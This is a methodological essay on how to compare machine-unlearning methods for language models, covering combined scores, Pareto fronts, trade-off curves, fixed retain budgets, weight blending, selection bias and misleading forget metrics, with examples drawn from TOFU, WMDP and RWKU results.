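Combined scores also affect which models are compared when researchers use them for tuning. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's configuration from about 27 trials by the harmonic mean of memorisation and utility, so both of their rankings compare models selected using that mean.

Suppose one GradDiff configuration scores 0.97 on memorisation and 0.79 on utility, as the published one does, and a gentler one scores 0.35 and 0.99. Their harmonic means are 0.87 and 0.52, so the search would select the first. If the gentler model had a privacy score of 0.6, its combined score with privacy would be 0.54, which would place it first in the ranking where GradDiff came last. The published table doesn't show whether such a configuration exists, but rescoring the released models could answer that question.

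The opposite mismatch occurs in the LUNAR experiments. Shen and colleagues tuned the baselines' learning rates for the lowest forget score, as long as the retain score stayed above roughly 0.8, and then compared the methods by deviation score. This rule allows a baseline to lose retained ability, which the deviation score then penalizes. On Gemma-7B, the selected DPO model had a forget score of 0.093 and a retain score of 0.785 on PISTOL. At those values, a one-point change in the retain score affects the deviation score as much as a 2.3-point change in the forget score. A lower learning rate might well have reduced DPO's deviation score of 23.4, though probably not to LUNAR's 6.3.

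### When one number is enough

An automatic search needs a rule for choosing which trial to keep, but separate scores for forgetting and retention often don't show which of two models is better. Yüce and colleagues ran 50 trials per method on TOFU, and having a person weigh forgetting against damage after each one would be impractical and hard to reproduce. Competition organizers also need a ranking to name a winner. Ramakrishna and colleagues counted only the best of up to five entries from each team, so they had to define "best" even before comparing teams.

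For an automatic search, the harmonic mean has an advantage over a plain average. An untouched model, with no forgetting and full utility, has a plain average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0. So does a model that forgot everything by losing all its abilities. A search that uses the harmonic mean will at least avoid these two useless results.

The choice of formula also matters less when the differences are large. Yang and colleagues compared three ways of mixing unlearned models on Qwen2.5-7B. The deviation scores were 80, 47 and 43, and the root-mean-square scores were 5.98, 6.95 and 7.11. Both put the three in the same order, even though their exchange rates move in opposite directions. (Both also use extraction strength, which makes agreement more likely.)

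If one model is better on both scores, no exchange rate is needed to rank them. In Yang and colleagues' WMDP results for Zephyr-7B, BS-T had the lowest forget accuracy of seven tuned methods, 26.6 percent, and the highest MMLU accuracy, 52.6 percent, so every formula above would put it first. Second place depends on the exchange rate. LUNAR scored 27.0 on the forget questions and 50.2 on MMLU, while SatImp scored 27.6 and 51.5. LUNAR is better only if one point of forgetting is worth more than about 2.2 points of MMLU, and the 0.6-point difference in forgetting is smaller than the standard error.

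This break-even rate is easy to calculate for any two models, and readers can choose between them by judging whether the actual rate is above or below it. A developer that knows roughly what rate applies to its product can build that rate into the combined score before the search begins, and can then reasonably use that one number to choose. Researchers who recommend a method to developers with different products can't know the rate for each product, so they also need to publish the separate scores, preferably for [several retain levels](#) rather than for one chosen model.

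## Trade-off curves between forgetting and retention

A trade-off curve shows the best forget score a method reaches at each retain score. Developers who accept different losses in retain score can use the same curve, because each can look up the forget score at their own limit.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on both forgetting and retention and better on at least one, so it is the better choice however much damage is acceptable. The models that no other model dominates make up the Pareto front. Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, give the same definition in terms of training losses, with low loss preferred on the retain data and high loss on the forget data. Researchers can discard dominated models before choosing a combined score.

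Checking for dominance resolves part of the disagreement between the two TOFU rankings by Dorna and colleagues. SimNPO scored higher than UNDIAL and IdkNLL on memorisation, privacy and utility, so it ranks above both under any formula that rewards higher scores on all three. If the aim is to match the retain model, memorisation should instead be judged by distance from that model's score of 0.31. SimNPO then dominates all seven other methods, because its memorisation score of 0.32 is the closest and its privacy and utility scores are the highest. These results apply only to the configurations that Dorna and colleagues selected, in a search that favoured high memorisation scores.

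Being on the Pareto front is weak evidence that a model has unlearned well. Bu and colleagues note that a model that has unlearned nothing can be on the front, since no other model retains more. Under their theorem on where training ends up, plain gradient ascent is also Pareto optimal, although it often badly damages the model.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) claim in the full title of *RULE* that their method "achieves forget-retain Pareto optimality". RULE uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for refusing questions about one person and answering similar questions about others. Their main results on RWKU, the benchmark about real public figures, cover 14 models. By overall forget and retain scores, nine are on the Pareto front: the original model, six baselines and two of the three final versions of RULE. The third version misses the front by 0.3 points of forgetting and 0.2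 of retention, differences too small to be meaningful.

RULE's results are still good, but the retain and forget scores are more informative than the claim of optimality. A developer who needs a retain score of at least 75 percent would choose the baseline SimNPO, with a forget score of 40.1, while one who can accept 73 percent would choose RULE for its lower forget score of 27.4.

### From a sweep to a curve

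A researcher can draw a trade-off curve in five steps:

1. Decide which configurations to run and when to save checkpoints, before seeing any scores.
2. Measure the forget and retain scores of every saved model and of the model before unlearning.
3. Sort the models from the highest retain score to the lowest. If two are tied, put the one with the lower forget score first.
4. Go down the list and keep a model only if its forget score is lower than that of every model above it.
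5. Plot the models that remain and join them with a staircase.

If model $i$ has forget score $F_i$ and retain score $R_i$, the curve at retain level $r$ is

$$F^*(r) = \min\{F_i : R_i \ge r\}$$

A staircase is safer than sloping lines, because a point halfway along a sloping line represents a model that nobody has built.

Checkpoints are the source of points that takes the least compute. Zhang and colleagues plotted models at successive training steps, from the original model toward more forgetting and less retention. One run can produce a whole curve this way, but only for one set of hyperparameters, and another learning rate might give better retention at every level of forgetting.

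Researchers can also vary the weight between the two losses. Bu and colleagues did this on TOFU with Phi-1.5, using the combined loss

$$c\,L_R - (1-c)\,L_F$$

where $L_R$ is the loss on the retain data and $L_F$ the loss on the forget data. Setting $c = 0$ gives gradient ascent, $c = 0.5$ gives the standard form of GradDiff, and $c = 1$ gives ordinary training on the retain data. They joined the results for different values of $c$ with a line and plotted other methods as single points for comparison.

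They also restate a proof that any model minimising this loss, for $c$ strictly between 0 and 1, is Pareto optimal. This suggests varying $c$ should produce points on the front, but they caution that the result holds only for the global minimum, which training may not reach. There may not even be a minimum, because the forget loss can grow without limit. The proof also concerns training losses rather than test scores. Varying $c$ is a sensible way to get a range of models, but they may not be the best available.

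An invented example shows why comparing one model per method isn't enough. Suppose three configurations of method A have WMDP and MMLU accuracies of (45, 58), (35, 56) and (28, 50), while three of method B have (50, 58), (33, 57) and (27, 44). The table gives the lowest WMDP accuracy each method achieves at five minimum levels of MMLU accuracy.

| Lowest acceptable MMLU | Method A | Method B | Better method |
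|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 45 | 50 | A |
| 57 | 45 | 33 | B |
| 56 | 35 | 33 | B |
| 50 | 28 | 33 | A |
| 44 | 28 | 27 | B |

Method B is better if MMLU must stay at 56 or above, and method A is better if 50 is enough. The Pareto front for all six models contains two models from each method, so either method could truthfully be reported as reaching it.

### Comparing methods at a fixed retain budget

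The simplest fair way to compare methods is to limit how much retain performance each may lose, then compare their lowest forget scores within that limit. Researchers need to set the limit before they see the results because, in the invented example, anyone who set it afterwards could choose which method won.

The budget should also be set at a loss that someone would accept. In the WMDP comparison by Koh and colleagues, the eight methods scored between 34.3 and 36.2 percent on MMLU, a general exam, down from 45.0 for the original model, StableLM Zephyr 3B. The scores were closely matched, but every method had lost roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

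At that level, the forgetting was barely selective. Koh and colleagues' method, ETW, removed 59 percent of the model's advantage over guessing in biology and 49 percent of its advantage on MMLU. Gradient ascent and two other methods removed a larger share of the advantage on MMLU than in biology. RMU removed about five sixths of Zephyr-7B's biology advantage while lowering MMLU by one point, although Zephyr-7B is a different and stronger model. A ranking at 35 percent is of little use to a developer who can accept a loss of only one or two points, and the methods could rank differently at that smaller loss.

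*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* shows how much its damage limit matters. Its method, GraphSU, extends forgetting to training examples related to those a user wants removed. The forget score is leakage, the percentage of probing prompts that still elicit the forgotten answer. The retain score is perplexity on retained answers, where lower is better. The table gives the unfiltered front for removing complete TOFU answers from GPT-2 Medium, an older, smaller language model.

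| Method | Leakage | Retain perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99.9% | 1.24 |
| SELU | 92.9% | 1.29 |
| GraphSU | 46.8% | 3.27 |
| GRU | 38.1% | 79.11 |

GraphSU has the lowest leakage when perplexity is limited to 10. GRU leaks less if there is no limit, but at a perplexity that few users would tolerate. The paper treats the limit as a practical safeguard and reports that GraphSU leaks least at every limit from 5 to 50. On the task of removing everything about an entity, GraphSU's perplexity was 4.94, just under the lowest of these limits, so a limit of 4.9 would have excluded it.

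This front has only one configuration per method, so it compares those configurations rather than the methods themselves, and it can't show what GRU would achieve at a perplexity of 10. GRU's settings were too destructive on GPT-2 Medium and too gentle on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, where it had a perplexity of 1.08 and a leakage of 93.3 percent. A hyperparameter sweep might have found a useful result between these extremes.

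Li and colleagues came closer to a full trade-off curve by plotting WMDP and MMLU accuracy across their hyperparameter search for CUT and three baselines. A reader can choose a minimum MMLU accuracy and look for the lowest WMDP accuracy among the settings that meet it.

The choice of limit hardly affects the main conclusion, because the published CUT model dominates all three baselines. It lost 1.5 points on MMLU, so only a limit below 1.5 points would exclude it.

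### Area under the curve

A researcher who doesn't want to depend on one budget can average over a range of them. If $r_0$ is the lowest acceptable retain score and $r_1$ is the original model's retain score, the area under the curve is

$$\mathrm{AUC}(r_0) = \int_{r_0}^{r_1} \big(1 - F^*(r)\big)\,dr$$

A larger area means more forgetting across the range. Dividing it by $r_1 - r_0$ gives the average amount of forgetting.

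Zhang and colleagues calculated areas on RWKU for retain thresholds from 0.4 to 0.7. They started at 0.4 because they consider a model below that level to have collapsed. RULE had the largest area at every threshold, while gradient ascent and SimNPO had no area at thresholds of 0.6 and above.

The zeros may reflect too few points rather than too much damage. In the main results, gradient ascent and SimNPO had final retain scores of 79.8 and 76.5 percent, well above the threshold. If the calculation measures area only between neighbouring points, a method with a single point above the threshold gets zero, however good that point is. Counting the original model as a point for every method and drawing the curve as a staircase would avoid this problem.

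The threshold can also determine which method ranks better. In the invented example, the average WMDP accuracy for MMLU limits from 50 to 58 is 37.5 for method A and 35.1 for method B, so B is better. Extending the range down to 44 changes the averages to 33.4 and 34.2, and A becomes better. The area weights every retain level in the range equally, including levels no developer would accept, so it is most useful over a narrow range of realistic losses, such as zero to three MMLU points.

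### Matching retain scores by blending weights

Wang and colleagues adjust the models after unlearning until their retain scores match, then compare only the forget scores. They call this calibration, and it works as follows:

1. Run each unlearning method and keep a copy of the original model.
2. Blend the two sets of weights. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta$ the unlearned one, the blend is $(1-\alpha)\theta_0 + \alpha\theta$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
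3. Find the largest $\alpha$ at which the blend keeps more than a chosen share $\tau$ of the original retain score. The share should be close to 1.
4. Compare the forget scores of the resulting blends.

Taking the largest $\alpha$ preserves as much of the forgetting as the retain limit allows. Wang and colleagues measured both scores by extraction strength.

An alternative to blending is to retune each method until its retain score reaches the target. However, Wang and colleagues found that small changes in settings had large effects, and that even intensive tuning often failed to restore enough retention. Blending needs no further unlearning runs. Wang and colleagues tested it with four methods and two models on the 10-author TOFU task, and found that the forget and retain scores both changed smoothly with $\alpha$, mostly in one direction.

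Calibration revealed opposite problems in two popular methods. Before blending, gradient ascent scored near zero on both forget and retain questions, so the model was useless. NPO's forget score was still well above zero, so it had forgotten too little. On raw scores, gradient ascent would have looked better at forgetting and NPO better at retention, with no way to choose between them. In one example, calibration showed that NPO was better overall.

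The published retain scores match only roughly. On the largest TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, they range from 0.70 to 0.79, compared with 0.83 before unlearning. Equal forget scores can therefore hide a real difference in retention. On Phi-1.5 with 10 authors to forget, KL and NPO both had a forget score of 0.377, but NPO's retain score stayed at the original model's 0.443, while KL's fell 14 percent to 0.382.

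Blending can reduce forgetting in a model that unlearned too aggressively, but it can't increase forgetting in one that stopped too early, because $\alpha$ can't exceed 1. A gentle configuration therefore keeps its high retain score and may look poor at forgetting, although a longer run might have done well.

A researcher can also trace a trade-off curve with little compute by running unlearning once and scoring the blend at, say, ten values of $\alpha$. The curve describes unlearning followed by blending, so a developer who relies on it has to use a blended model. Another configuration of the same method could give a different curve, so blending doesn't replace the hyperparameter sweep.

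Dorna and colleagues object to several parts of this evaluation. Wang and colleagues relied on extraction strength alone, though nobody has shown that it captures every aspect of forgetting. They didn't use a privacy measure, which could have detected excess forgetting, or check whether the model still writes fluently when asked about forgotten subjects. The choice of metrics for tuning is also still unsettled. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison has the same limitations to a lesser degree.

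These are good reasons to measure more than extraction strength, but they aren't objections to blending. A researcher could match models on MMLU or fluency and then compare them on several forget and privacy scores. Matching on one retain score doesn't guarantee a match on the others, so the comparison should report those too.

### Luck and search effort

A front drawn from test scores keeps the luckiest models, so every point on it can have selection bias. Luck can even create the appearance of a trade-off. Suppose 50 configurations have identical true scores and differ only by independent errors on the two tests. The expected number of models on the front is

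$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{50} \approx 4.5$$

These four or five models would seem to offer a choice between more forgetting and more retention, although they are equally good at both. On WMDP biology and MMLU, the lowest forget score would be about 2.9 points too low on average, and the highest retain score would be about 0.9 points too high.

Two runs of the same method could appear on a trade-off front as if they were different compromises. Dang and colleagues' rerun of RMU on Zephyr-7B scored 2.4 points lower in biology than the original run, which indicates more forgetting, but it also scored slightly lower on MMLU, at 56.8 percent against 57.1, so neither run dominates the other. Requiring an MMLU score of at least 57 percent would exclude the rerun but not the original.

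Selecting configurations on validation data can remove the luck that comes from particular test questions. The researcher finds the front using validation questions for both forgetting and retention, then plots the chosen configurations by their scores on the test questions. Some of these points may dominate others, but the researcher should still show them all, because removing the dominated ones would mean selecting by test score again. Rerunning the chosen configurations with new unlearning seeds also removes the advantage of a lucky run.

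Adding configurations to a sweep can improve a curve but never make it worse, because bad configurations stay off the front. In the invented example, if researchers had missed method B's second configuration, B's best WMDP accuracy at an MMLU limit of 56 would have been 50 instead of 33, and method A would have won by 15 points instead of losing by two.

A fair comparison of trade-off curves requires the same number of trials for every method, over search ranges that give each a reasonable chance of performing well. If the sweeps have different lengths, researchers can apply the expected-best formula of Dodge and colleagues separately at each retain level to compare the methods at the same number of trials without discarding any runs.

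### Uncertainty bands

Repeating even a well-designed sweep would give a somewhat different curve. To show this variation, researchers can run the whole sweep with several seeds, draw a curve for each, and plot the average and spread of the forget scores at each retain level. They can use less compute by rerunning only the chosen configurations and drawing error bars for both the forget and retain scores, since both vary. Resampling the test questions at the same time would also account for the uncertainty from having a limited number of them.

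The bands will be widest where the curve is steep. In the invented example, Method B's second configuration scores 57 on MMLU. If another seed lowered that to 55.9, the configuration would fall below a limit of 56, and B's best WMDP accuracy would jump from 33 to 50. An average over seeds could then fall between two common results, so researchers should also show the curve for each seed.

A paired comparison of the curves at a retain level chosen in advance is a better test of whether two methods differ than checking whether their bands overlap, since overlapping bands don't prove that the methods are equally good. A claim that one method is better at every retain level needs wider bands, because the curves could separate by chance at any of them.

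### When the metrics are wrong

Better sweeps and more seeds can't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing, such as the retain perplexity limit of 10 in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*. The paper compares GraphSU with a simpler version that unlearns only the examples listed for removal. When the task was to remove part of each TOFU answer, the simpler version met the limit with a retain perplexity of 7.9, but it could barely answer the questions it was supposed to retain. Its retain F1, which measures how closely its answers match the correct ones, was only 3.2 percent, compared with 55.1 percent for GraphSU.

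The forget score can be just as misleading. Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting by ROUGE-L, which compares the wording of the model's answer with the correct one. RULE trains the model to refuse, and a refusal shares few words with the correct answer whether or not the model still retains that answer. Their curves are good evidence that RULE makes a model decline questions about one person while answering others, which may be enough for a chat product, but weak evidence that RULE removes the knowledge.

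Dorna and colleagues tested how well such metrics detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on data that included the TOFU facts to be forgotten and 30 on similar data without those facts, then calculated how often each metric gave a higher score to a model from the first group than to one from the second. ROUGE did so for 79 percent of pairs, extraction strength for 92 percent and their version of the truth ratio for 95 percent. A forget axis based on ROUGE would have put about one in five of these pairs in the wrong order.
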